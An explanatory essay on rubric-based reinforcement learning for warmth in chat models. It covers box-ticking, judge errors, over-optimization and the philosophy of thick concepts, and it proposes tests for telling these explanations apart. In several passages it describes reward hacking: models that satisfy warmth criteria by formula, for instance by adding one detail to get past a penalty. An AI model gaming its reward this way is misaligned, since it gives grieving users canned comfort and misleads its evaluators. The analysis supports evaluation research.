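# Does rubric-trained warmth survive new wording, a hidden rubric or independent judges?

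## Warmth rubrics, box-ticking and the three transfer tests

Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, can change how a model sounds by training it further after it has learned to write. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scorer grades them, and the training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In mathematics or programming, a short program can do the grading because an answer is right or wrong. Warmth can't be checked that way, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights, and a judge, in most cases a second language model, scores each reply against it. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, trained models for emotional support on a rubric of five criteria: relevance to the user's emotional need, fluency, empathy, consistency of persona, and safety.

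A model trained on a warmth rubric can end up box-ticking, meeting the criteria by formula while its replies lack the quality the criteria stand for. Researchers can test for this by rewording the criteria, withholding the rubric, or using judges who played no part in the training, and checking whether the gain in warmth transfers. No study known as of October 2026 runs all three tests on a single warmth-trained model. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest. Three judge models evaluated its rubric-trained models, and fifteen human annotators evaluated one of the rubric-trained models, but the main experiments include no retest with reworded criteria.

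### A four-item rubric and two replies

Suppose a user writes to a chat assistant: "My dad died on Tuesday. I keep picking up the phone to ring him about the football, and then I remember." Under an invented rubric, the reply should name the user's feeling, validate it, offer support, and end with an invitation to continue. Here are two invented replies.

> **Reply A.** I'm so sorry for your loss. It sounds like you're feeling deep grief and sadness right now. Those feelings are completely valid, and everyone grieves in their own way. I'm here to support you through this difficult time. Would you like to tell me more about how you're feeling?

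> **Reply B.** Of course you still reach for the phone. He was the one you rang about the football for years, and it's only been a few days. He must have been good company for a match. If the calls to the registrar and the funeral home get to be too much, I can write out what to say.

The judge marks each criterion 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
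| Names the user's feeling | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Validates the feeling | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Offers support | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends with an invitation to continue | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted share met | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Reply B loses four points out of ten because it contains no word for an emotion and ends with a remark about the father. Many readers would probably still call it the warmer of the two. This guess could be wrong, because Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that raters thought model-written replies were more empathic than human ones, even though most of the model-written replies followed one template.

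That template looks much like the first half of Reply A. Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted supportive language into ten "tactics", including validation, paraphrasing, advice and questioning, and recorded the order in which they appeared. The typical model reply sometimes opened with an expression of emotion ("I'm really sorry to hear that"), then alternated paraphrasing with validation before giving advice and information. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, applied the same ten tactics to longer conversations and found that models repeated tactics from one turn to the next.

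Gueorguieva and colleagues prompted their models but did not train them on a rubric, so some of the formula is probably there before any warmth training begins. In their first study, though, the models rarely offered to help or asked a question, which are the last two items of the example rubric. A model trained on that rubric might therefore keep its old opening and acquire a new ending. It would be a mistake to blame the rubric for all of Reply A, and any test of rubric-trained warmth needs replies from the same model before the training as a baseline.

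### From rubric to reward

The score in the bottom row of the table comes from a formula that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, both use:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the judge's mark, 0 or 1. Dividing by the total weight keeps $R$ between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

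Reply A meets everything on the list, so it scores 1 under any choice of positive weights. No reweighting of the four items can put Reply B ahead. A penalty can. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the formula in which a criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a reply earns the points by avoiding it:

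$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k s_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-s_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The example could include a fifth criterion, "the reply could go to any bereaved person without a word changed", with weight −5. Reply A would then fall to 10/15, about 0.67, while Reply B, which avoids the fault, scores 11/15, about 0.73. (At a weight of −4 the two replies tie.) But a model could keep Reply A and add one detail: "It sounds like you're feeling deep grief about your dad and the football." That sentence avoids the penalty and brings the score back to 1.

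The reward then has to change the model. Most of the work on rubric training uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in the DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt the model writes a group of replies; Gunjal and colleagues sampled sixteen, Yuan and colleagues eight, Huang and colleagues six. The judge scores each one. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for reply $i$ by subtracting the group's mean reward $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

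$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how a reply compares with the other replies to the same prompt.

Suppose four replies to the bereaved user are scored on the original four-item rubric. One resembles Reply A and gets 1.0, two resemble Reply B and get 0.6, and a curt one gets 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so Reply A's advantage is +1.41 and the curt reply's is −1.41. Reply B's advantage is 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. After more training, suppose three of the four replies resemble Reply A and one resembles Reply B. The mean is now 0.9 and Reply B's advantage is −1.73, so training now discourages it even though its wording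 and score haven't changed.

Eventually every reply in a group may score 1.0. The advantages are then all zero, and the model learns nothing more from that prompt. A reply that met all four criteria and was also warm would get the same reward as Reply A.

Yang and colleagues give another reason why formulas spread. Many criteria are generic and recur across prompts, so an easy way of satisfying one of them is rewarded on every prompt that uses it. Their example is a model that opens each answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so counts as "well-organized" every time. All four items in the warmth rubric are generic in this way and would apply equally well to a lost job or a death.

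Actual training set-ups differ from the example. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, where the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. That judge could mark Reply A down for sounding canned, which the explicit sum does not allow. In Yuan and colleagues' training, the rubric supplied a third of the reward, and the rest came from correct formatting and correctly labelling the user's emotion. Huang and colleagues had a separate model write a new rubric at each turn of the conversation, dividing the weight among cognitive, affective and proactive empathy (roughly, understanding the user's situation, acknowledging the emotion, and helping the person move forward).

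### Two explanations of box-ticking

One explanation is that the designers wrote the rubric badly. Its four items list things to include but nothing to avoid, and stock phrases satisfy them as easily as attention to the person does. On this view, a rubric with more specific criteria and penalties for canned language would produce warm replies.

The other explanation is that warmth is unitemizable, meaning that no finite list of separately checkable criteria captures it, because a reply's warmth depends on how its parts fit a particular person at a particular moment. This idea is related to what philosophers call shapelessness. If so, each improved rubric would produce a subtler formula, as the fifth criterion did above.

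Huang and colleagues' rubric shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart by reading criteria. Under its definition of affective empathy, replies should help users feel seen "rather than relying on exaggerated or formulaic displays of empathy". That might be careful drafting, or it might be a concession that the judge must recognize real empathy unaided, since the definition gives no way of checking for it.

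Judges also make mistakes, which is a separate problem from these two. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish cases where the training judge credits a criterion that stronger judges reject from cases where the judges apply the rubric correctly but the rubric itself favours the worse reply. One recurring error they describe is treating implied content as if the reply had stated it. A judge that made this error would credit Reply B with naming the user's grief, because the grief is obvious, and Reply B would score 0.8. A change in scores can therefore be due to the judge alone, and not to the rubric or the warmth of the replies.

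### The three tests

Each test has two variants, and they examine different things.

| Test | Variant | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Re-scoring | The wording that the judge reads | The replies and the judge |
| Rewording | Retraining | The wording behind the reward | The starting model, the prompts and the judge |
| Withholding | From the model | Whether the rubric stands in the model's prompt | The trained model |
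| Withholding | From the judge | Whether the judge reads the rubric | The replies |
| Independent judging | Another language model | The judge | The replies and, if the tester chooses, the rubric |
| Independent judging | Naive raters | The judge, now a person with no knowledge of the rubric | The replies |

Re-scoring the same replies under a reworded rubric tests the judge. If "names the user's feeling" becomes "puts the user's emotion into words", neither reply in the example should gain or lose a point. If the scores do change, the judge has been responding to the phrasing. Some change is likely anyway, because language-model judges are generally sensitive to the details of their prompts, as Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. Scoring the untrained model's replies under both wordings measures how much of the change is ordinary noise. The paraphrase also has to keep the meaning.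 "Shows an understanding of how the user feels" is an easier criterion than the original, and Reply B meets it.

Retraining on paraphrased criteria tests the training itself. The tester puts a second copy of the starting model through the same process with the new wording in the reward, then compares what the two models write. This requires several full training runs, because two runs on an identical rubric would also differ somewhat by chance, and a single pair cannot separate that difference from the effect of wording. Mahmoud and colleagues were limited to one run per configuration in their own experiments. *Rubric Dropout* is a related method in which Yang and colleagues removed a random subset of criteria from the reward at each training step but left the wording of the criteria unchanged.

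Withholding the rubric from a model only makes sense if the model had it at some point. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model only the user's prompt during training, so the rubric influenced it only through the reward. For evaluation, they added the rubric to the model's instructions, sampled replies, and measured how much less probability the same model assigned to those replies without the rubric. A small difference means that the model already writes as if the rubric were in its instructions. But the measure can't distinguish a model that always produces Reply A from one that has become warm in a way the rubric happens to describe, because both would show almost no difference.

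In rubric-free judging, the judge reads Reply A and Reply B without seeing the rubric and picks the better one overall. This produces a preference instead of a sum from the reward formula. The wording of the question also matters. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their judges about factual correctness, completeness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality, which suits medical and scientific answers. The same judge could easily give different answers to "Which reply is warmer?" and "Which reply is better?", especially when the user needs information as well as comfort.

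Independent judging by another language model is the cheapest of the three tests, and researchers have used it most. Giving the new judge the same rubric isolates the training judge's errors. Yuan and colleagues' evaluation matched this design in one respect, because a GPT-5-mini judge scored the finished models on the same five criteria used for the training reward. A high score on those criteria doesn't show that they capture empathy. Judges from different companies may also share blind spots, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge about their own panel of three.

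Few human evaluations of empathetic models use strictly naive raters, people who have neither seen the rubric nor trained on it. In Yuan and colleagues' study, three psychology experts compared replies using the five training criteria. Huang and colleagues came closer by having fifteen annotators choose the best of three replies with the model names hidden, but all of them had backgrounds related to psychology. People who have learned to reflect a client's feeling, validate it and invite the client to say more may already judge replies by criteria similar to the example rubric. A naive rater also differs from the training judge both in being a person and in lacking the rubric, so a fall in scores could come from either difference. Having a second group of people score the same replies with the rubric would separate the two effects.

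## The argument that warmth cannot be reduced to a checklist

The idea that no checklist could capture warmth draws on a debate in moral philosophy about words such as "kind", "cruel" and "tactful". Philosophers call the concepts behind these words thick, because they evaluate and describe at once. Someone who calls an act cruel is normally condemning it, and is also saying that it has something to do with causing suffering. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate but describe very little. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985, and *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017) includes "kind" among its standard examples.

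If warmth is a concept of this sort, the debate bears on whether it can be reduced to a checklist. But the philosophers' arguments are about descriptions without evaluative words, and many rubric items contain such words.

### The disentangling argument

John McDowell put forward the argument in a 1981 essay against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes such as approval and do not state facts. R. M. Hare, one of the non-cognitivists he had in mind, divided the meaning of a word like "kind" into a neutral description of certain conduct and an approval of whatever fits the description. McDowell doubted that the two parts always come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his reasoning as two premises and a conclusion, which look like this when "warm" is the word in question:

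1. If "warm" comes apart into a non-evaluative description that fits all and only the warm things, plus a favourable attitude, then a person could learn which things are warm, including new ones, without understanding what anyone sees in warmth.
2. Nobody could learn to go on to new cases in that way.
3. So "warm" does not come apart into those two pieces.

The first premise follows from the roles assigned to the two parts. If the description alone determines which things are warm, the attitude plays no part in classifying them. An outsider who had watched people label a thousand replies could in principle work out the description and continue labelling, even if warmth meant nothing to her.

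Most of the dispute is about the second premise. McDowell's outsider doesn't admire warmth and, as Blomberg (2007) stresses in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, doesn't even try to understand why others do. An anthropologist can learn a community's moral words without adopting its values, but Williams thought that she would have to grasp imaginatively what the words are for. Suppose the outsider notices that warm replies to bereaved people tend to say something fond about the person who died. Then a user writes that he is relieved his father has died, because his father used to beat him. Anyone who understands why people want warmth from each other can see immediately that a fond remark about the father would be dreadful, but the outsider has only her list of what warm replies contain, so she would make one.

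She could add an exception for violent fathers, but McDowell's supporters expect that she would then need another, which she couldn't predict from her records.

Hare thought the second premise was false. In a passage Blomberg quotes, Hare imagines a hard-bitten person who can recognize the qualities others call kind but does not esteem them. Hare thinks this person could easily predict that people will also call someone kind whose qualities differ slightly from the usual ones. Blomberg objects that this assumes what McDowell disputes, that the qualities people call kind already form a group that someone can recognize without evaluating anything. He calls the result a stand-off between intuitions and puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare has to hold that every thick concept can be separated into a description and an evaluation, while McDowell needs only one exception.

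Warmth might not be that one concept. On Blomberg's reading, Simon Blackburn, a later non-cognitivist, accepts that "funny" and "gross" have no unifying description but thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do. Warmth is hard to place in either group, because repetition can spoil it, as with humour, but most people could give a rough account of what it involves, as with courage.

The argument also applies to people who are not trying to define warmth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* makes this point with water and H2O, which are the same substance although neither concept contains the other. Similarly, a rubric designer might claim to have found a set of behaviours that always goes with warmth, whatever the word means. If the set did match, an outsider could use it to sort new replies, which McDowell says is impossible.

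### Shapelessness

In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) finds an explanation in McDowell's essay for why the outsider would fail. She takes the "shape" of a concept to be whatever the things that fall under it have in common. Animals may have little chemistry in common, but they share the non-evaluative property of being animals, so the concept of an animal has a non-evaluative shape. An evaluative concept is shapeless in the relevant sense if no non-evaluative feature unites its cases. Inventing a new word would then not help the outsider, because there would be no unifying non-evaluative feature for it to name.

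Roberts's main example is tact. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, and so can staying in it and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it is tactful if it stops someone from making a blunder. She infers that a feature that makes one act tactful may make no difference to another, or may make it tactless, a view philosophers call holism. The reward formula in the example rubric, by contrast, adds the same two points for naming the user's feeling, whoever the user is.

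Tact still depends on ordinary facts. Most philosophers accept that two cases can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, a principle known as supervenience. McDowell argues that supervenience doesn't guarantee a pattern. Each warm reply may be warm because of its words, its timing and its reader, yet there may be no way to pick out warm replies as a group in those terms. Roberts adds that the relevant facts may extend far beyond the act itself. "Of course you still reach for the phone" might be warm the first time a grieving man reads it and sound mechanical the third time. A judge that sees only the latest reply can't tell whether it is warm or mechanical.

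The shapelessness thesis still allows rough guidance. Roberts accepts that tactful acts may generally have something to do with concern for other people's feelings, as long as nobody treats this as an exact match. So a defender of the thesis can agree that most warm replies to bereaved people acknowledge the loss, and even that a rubric should mention it.

There is no proof of the thesis. Roberts says that McDowell doesn't offer one and that there is no conclusive argument against it either. The case for the thesis is that it would explain the outsider's failure, but this won't persuade anyone who agrees with Hare that she could succeed.

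### Horses, redwoods and good philosophers

Väyrynen takes a different line from Hare in *Shapelessness in Context*. He is willing to grant that the outsider fails, but denies that the failure is specific to evaluation. "Painful" isn't an evaluative word, yet it seems impossible to say which things are painful without relying on an understanding of pain. "Horse" and "red" are also notoriously hard to analyse. In his example from biology, removing a gene may have no effect on how a body part develops, because another gene does the same job, while removing a few cells may disrupt development badly. Terms for bodily structures might therefore match no description at the level of genes and cells, yet biologists use them without difficulty.

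His general explanation is that many words cannot be defined without using the word itself. If that is right, failed attempts to describe warmth without mentioning warmth are little evidence that it is special. The same would be true of "horse", a word that children learn from picture books.

McDowell could accept the comparison, because he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on training that no independently understandable rule fully captures. Väyrynen replies that few other defenders of shapelessness would want to accept it. For rubrics, accepting it would mean that warmth is no harder to itemize than many things developers already train models to recognize.

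Väyrynen's second point is more encouraging for rubric writers. Many evaluative words shift with context, as "old" does. An old bumblebee and an old redwood are very different ages, so nobody should expect a single standard to cover both. Within one context, though, the standard may be quite definite. People disagree about what makes a good philosopher, but a hiring committee can agree on the qualities it wants (clarity and originality, say) and how much each counts. Väyrynen sees no reason why the people who clearly meet that standard should not form a fairly unified group.

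This is close to a defence of weighted rubrics, provided that each one covers a narrow enough situation. Huang and colleagues came close to using such rubrics by having a model write a new one at every turn of a conversation. But a committee still has to evaluate clarity and originality, so the example supports lists of evaluative criteria more than lists of observable behaviours. It's also unclear how narrow the situation would have to be. If warmth towards this man on this evening needs its own standard, writing the rubric may take as much understanding as writing the reply.

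### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a more direct objection to shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples, then apply the words to new cases and agree with one another often enough to have a conversation. If the examples had no non-evaluative pattern in common, it is hard to see how they could prepare anyone for the next case. Since people do learn these words, the argument goes, there must be a pattern, whether or not anybody can state it.

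A defender of shapelessness can answer that there is a pattern, but an evaluative one. On this view, a child learns "kind" by coming to care about what kind people care about, rather than by collecting features of behaviour, and she recognizes new cases through this concern. But everything she learns from reaches her as sights, sounds and words, and her response to a new case must depend on these somehow.

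In another answer, which Blomberg reports, Jonathan Dancy argued that artificial neural networks and prototype theories show it is at least possible for a learner to master a shapeless concept. Prototype theories hold that people classify things by their likeness to typical examples, and neither this process nor a neural network requires a rule that the learner could write down. Yet a network that sorted every case correctly would be computing some function of its non-evaluative inputs, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that this function is the pattern they were looking for. McDowell's side could reply that a function unified only by the verdicts it produces is not a real similarity.

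It may not matter for a rubric which side of this exchange is right, because a pattern that exists only in the settings of a neural network, or in the brain of someone with good manners, isn't a list of separately checkable criteria. Blackburn makes a more modest point, also reported by Blomberg, that concepts with a shape should be easier to teach and learn. That is some reason to expect most everyday concepts to have a shape, but not enough to establish whether warmth does.

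### Reductive analyses

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka accept that the outsider might fail but still think that philosophers can analyse thick concepts into simpler parts. On their analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The meaning of "just" doesn't specify those features. On a similar analysis of warmth, invented for this report, calling a reply "warm" means that it is good and that it has certain features, to do with showing care for the person addressed, that make any reply with them good.

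The outsider has trouble because, although she can understand "to do with showing care", she can't tell which features of that type are the good ones without making evaluations. For some virtue words, Elstein and Hurka include a further evaluation in the description. On their account, a courageous act involves accepting harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so the outsider would also need to know what counts as a good.

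Part of the case for this kind of analysis comes from disagreement. Robert Nozick and John Rawls held very different theories of distributive justice, yet they seem to have been arguing about the same thing, perhaps because both were looking for whatever makes a distribution good. Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, doubts this explanation because Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who holds justice in contempt, also seems to be talking about justice. Similarly, someone who thinks software shouldn't be warm can still argue with its designers about how warm it is.

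Roberts uses "tactful" to compare several analyses with the view that thick concepts are irreducible. Two questions show the differences that matter for checklists.

| View of "tactful" | Do all tactful acts share some non-evaluative feature? | Does a non-evaluative description fit tactful acts and nothing else? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | Yes | Yes, and it is part of the meaning |
| Blackburn, roughly | Yes | No, because context decides whether the shared feature is good |
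| Elstein and Hurka | Yes, a feature of a general type | Yes, but the meaning does not specify it |
| A further reductive analysis that Roberts constructs | Yes, a feature of a general type | No |
| Irreducible thickness | Not necessarily | No |

Elstein and Hurka's view is the most useful one for somebody who thinks warmth rubrics are just badly written. If it holds for warmth, the right criteria exist, but thinking about the meaning of "warm" won't reveal them, and the designer has to find out which ways of showing care are actually good. Roberts constructs an analysis that accepts shapelessness and still explains "tactful" partly in terms of "good". A concept can therefore be shapeless without being unanalysable, so shapelessness alone isn't enough to prove that warmth can't be reduced to a checklist. To show that "tactful" is irreducibly thick, Roberts says, one must add that calling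 an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it good.

### Is warmth a thick concept?

Kindness and cruelty are standard examples of thick concepts, but warmth isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes linguistic tests of whether evaluation is part of a word's meaning. It sounds contradictory to say that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but not bad in any way for being cruel. "Her reply was warm and not good in any way for it" also sounds odd, though perhaps less so. The evaluation in "warm" is easy to set aside, since "Whether or not it's a good thing, the new assistant is warm" seems an ordinary remark.

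People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" tend to avoid the word even in questions and denials, where they would not be calling anyone chaste. But someone who dislikes warm software can comfortably ask whether a product is warm. Phrases like "too warm for a bank" are weak evidence on whether "warm" is evaluative, since people also complain that music is too loud, and "loud" isn't evaluative.

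These tests suggest that "warm" is less firmly evaluative than "kind", although they rest on intuitions that other speakers may not share. Väyrynen argues that if a word isn't evaluative in meaning, the shapelessness thesis doesn't apply to it. If "warm" is such a word, warmth is one more descriptive concept that is hard to spell out. Kirchin would be readier to count it as evaluative, because he thinks a concept can be evaluative even if some uses of it express no view for or against. Roberts's defender of irreducible thickness can say much the same, since on that view tact may be good in one case and bad in another.

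Psychologists use the word "warmth" differently. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu published in 2002, warmth and competence are the two main dimensions on which people judge social groups. People see a group as warm if it seems to mean well, and as competent if it seems able to act on its intentions. To measure warmth, researchers ask people to rate groups on traits such as friendly, sincere and trustworthy, then average the ratings. These studies tend to find that older people are seen as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but not very warm.

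The ratings concern the general reputation of a group, whereas asking whether a particular message to a grieving man was warm concerns one person's manner towards another on one occasion. "Trustworthy" also fits the everyday meaning of "warm" badly, because a reserved friend may deserve complete trust without being warm, and a swindler may be very warm.

The psychologists' scale shows that a short list of words can be a workable measure of warmth, but not that warmth consists of the items on the list. Respondents who have already formed a good impression of someone will probably rate that person as both friendly and sincere, so the ratings can agree because they all reflect that impression. When a rubric is used as a reward, the items come first. The model produces whatever meets them, and the designer hopes that warmth will follow. The words on the scale are also evaluative, or nearly so,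 and respondents have no neutral description of friendly conduct to check against.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a checklist cannot capture warmth may have any of these claims in mind:

- Warmth has no definition in non-evaluative terms.
- No finite list of criteria captures warmth, even if the criteria use evaluative words.
- Nobody can learn warmth from examples.

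If McDowell's argument works, it supports the claim about definitions, and its stronger form rules out any matching non-evaluative description. It does not establish the claim about lists. Suppose that a reply is warm exactly when it is kind and attentive, and that neither kindness nor warmth has a non-evaluative shape. Warmth would then, without contradiction, have no non-evaluative definition but be completely captured by a list of two items. Elstein and Hurka's account of courage has the same structure, with a few conditions that use the words "good" and "goods".

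"The reply is warm" is already a finite list with one item, so the claim that no list can capture warmth is worth discussing only if the list can't use the word "warm" or its close synonyms. The claim is then that no set of other judgements, each made separately, adds up to warmth. There is some reason to believe this, because every sentence in a reply might be kind while eight of them together are suffocating. A designer could add the item "the parts suit one another and the person", but a judge can't check that without considering the whole reply, and it is then doubtful that the criteria are still separate. None of the philosophers discussed here proves that such a list must fail.

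The claim about lists could also be true even if the claim about definitions is false. Warm replies might share an intricate non-evaluative pattern that no list of separate criteria could express. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness doesn't follow merely because a pattern is too complicated for language or thought to capture.

People learn "red" and "horse" from examples without being able to define them, so the lack of a definition doesn't prevent learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think a completely shapeless concept would be unlearnable, but because people obviously learn concepts like warmth, they conclude that those concepts are not completely shapeless. McDowell's side agrees that people learn them and disagrees only about how. Neither side holds that warmth is unlearnable, and someone who thought every rubric hopeless could still expect a model to learn warmth from well-chosen examples.

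The disentangling argument doesn't apply to a rubric item such as "responds with tact", because the item doesn't replace evaluation with neutral description. "Tactful" is the word Roberts uses to explain shapelessness. Other items are less obviously evaluative. Yuan and colleagues' rubric includes whether a reply is relevant to the user's emotional need, and Kirchin suggests, as one of his more radical proposals, that even "relevant" may be an evaluative concept. "Contains a word for an emotion" is about as neutral as a warmth criterion can be.

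A drawback of evaluative words, such as those in Huang and colleagues' definition of affective empathy, is that the rubric doesn't specify what tact requires with a particular person, so the judge must be able to recognize it.

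## What survival or collapse would show

Suppose a developer trains a model on the four-item warmth rubric, and the training judge scores its replies above the untrained model's on most prompts. But when people who have never seen the rubric compare the same pairs of replies, they barely prefer the trained model's, so its gain in warmth has collapsed under this test. The collapse could have happened because the rubric was badly written or because warmth can't be itemized. It could also have happened because the training judge made mistakes or the training went on too long, which can happen with any quality a developer tries to reward.

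### Judge error and over-optimization

A faulty judge can cause the problem even if the rubric stays the same. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the rubric reward whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as a blessing or a line praising the reply itself. In six of their eight set-ups, the total reward kept rising after the score without the bonus had levelled off or begun to fall. A warmth judge that gave too much credit for "I'm so sorry" could have the same effect, even if the criteria were good.

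Over-optimization is a more general problem. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with reward models, which are networks that predict which of two replies people will prefer. One large reward model stood in for the truth. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, optimized replies against those imperfect copies, and tracked what the large model made of the results. Its score rose at first and later fell, although the copies' scores kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed

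$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's replies have moved from those of the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and falls back to zero, its starting value, when $d$ is about 7.4.

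Rubric rewards can follow the same course. In one run from their experiments on rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions and evaluated it on a different set. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why scoring errors matter most among the highest-scoring replies. In the idealized solution it starts from, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This factor grows quickly with reward. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and Reply A scores 1.0 while Reply B scores 0.6, training makes Reply A $e^4$, or about 55, times more likely relative to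 Reply B than it was before. The paper calculates that moderate training could come close to the best possible result even if 90% of replies were misgraded, as long as the top 10% were ranked correctly. The example rubric is weak among the best replies because it already gives Reply A full marks, so it can't score a better reply higher.

The four explanations can all be true at once. A badly written rubric, for instance, leaves more errors for the model to exploit during long training. But each explanation has a different remedy: a better rubric, a different kind of reward, a better judge, or shorter training.

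### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted effect of each test on the trained model's gain over the untrained one. Each column assumes that one explanation is the main cause and that the model never saw the rubric during training.

| Test | Badly written rubric | Unitemizable warmth | Judge error | Over-optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same replies and judge, reworded rubric | Survives | Survives | Shrinks if the errors depend on phrasing | Mostly survives |
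| Retraining on a reworded rubric, then naive raters | Collapses again | Collapses again | Collapses again, perhaps with a new formula | Collapses again after equally long training |
| Model's prompt without the rubric | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Same rubric, reference judge | Survives | Survives | Shrinks | Grows early in training, may shrink later |
| Rubric-free judging | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks, unless the new judge makes the same errors | Grows early, then levels off or shrinks |
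| Naive raters | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Grows early, then levels off or shrinks |
| Naive raters, after repeated revision of the rubric | Recovers | Stays small | Recovers only if the new criteria are easier to judge | Recovers only if training stops in time |

The columns for a badly written rubric and for warmth that can't be itemized differ only in the last row. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of the criteria, so it omits whatever the designers omitted. Hiding the rubric changes nothing under any of the explanations if the model never saw it. Naive raters can show that something went wrong, but both explanations predict this, so their ratings don't help distinguish the two.

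Judge error is easier to identify, because a reference judge can apply the same rubric to the same replies. The reference judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) illustrates how much this matters with results for a rubric-trained medical model under two judges. Under a judge from the same family as the training judge, the model gained 17.7 points for coverage and lost 8.2 on physician-written criteria. Under an unrelated judge, it gained 5.5 and lost 28.1.

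Over-optimization develops during training, so testers need to save copies of the model throughout and have raters compare them. They also need a reference judge to distinguish over-optimization from judge error, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge's errors also accounted for more of the reward as training went on.

### Why one collapse decides little

Bayes' rule shows how little a single collapse should change anyone's mind. The probabilities here are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the rubric is badly written and that warmth is unitemizable, and ignores the other explanations for now. She expects the gain to collapse with naive raters with probability 0.8 if the rubric is badly written and 0.9 if warmth is unitemizable. After seeing a collapse, her probability that warmth is unitemizable should be

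$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.45}{0.85} \approx 0.53$$

Her probability for unitemizable warmth has risen from 50% to 53%. The collapse was likely under both explanations, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other. If she starts with 25% on each of the four explanations and also puts the probability of collapse at 0.8 under judge error and over-optimization, her probability for unitemizable warmth rises from 25% to 27%.

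Now suppose that the designers revise the rubric several times, retrain the model each time, and find that the revisions stop closing the gap between the rubric's verdict and the naive raters'. She might give this a probability of 0.2 if the original rubric was badly written, since a better one should have turned up, and 0.8 if warmth is unitemizable. From even odds, her probability that warmth is unitemizable rises to

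$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

(If 0.2 and 0.8 are her probabilities given that the first collapse has already happened, she should start from 53% instead, which gives 82%.)

Most of this increase depends on the 0.2. Designers may run out of ideas long before they have tried every possible rubric, and if she thinks there is a 0.6 chance of that, the result is only 57%.

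There is some evidence that revision can stall even when a list of criteria should work. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated rubric revision. In each round, a language model writes a reply that meets every criterion but does the task badly, a separate judge confirms the defect, and another model repairs the rubric. The finished rubrics were better at picking the stronger of two replies, raising average accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1% across nine test sets. But accuracy rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, on benchmark suites that include mathematics and programming. Final accuracy on one of the mathematics sets was 83.3%. These results don't show that mathematical correctness can't be itemized. A plateau for warmth would be stronger evidence that warmth can't be itemized if the same people had used the same method to write a good rubric for something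 else.

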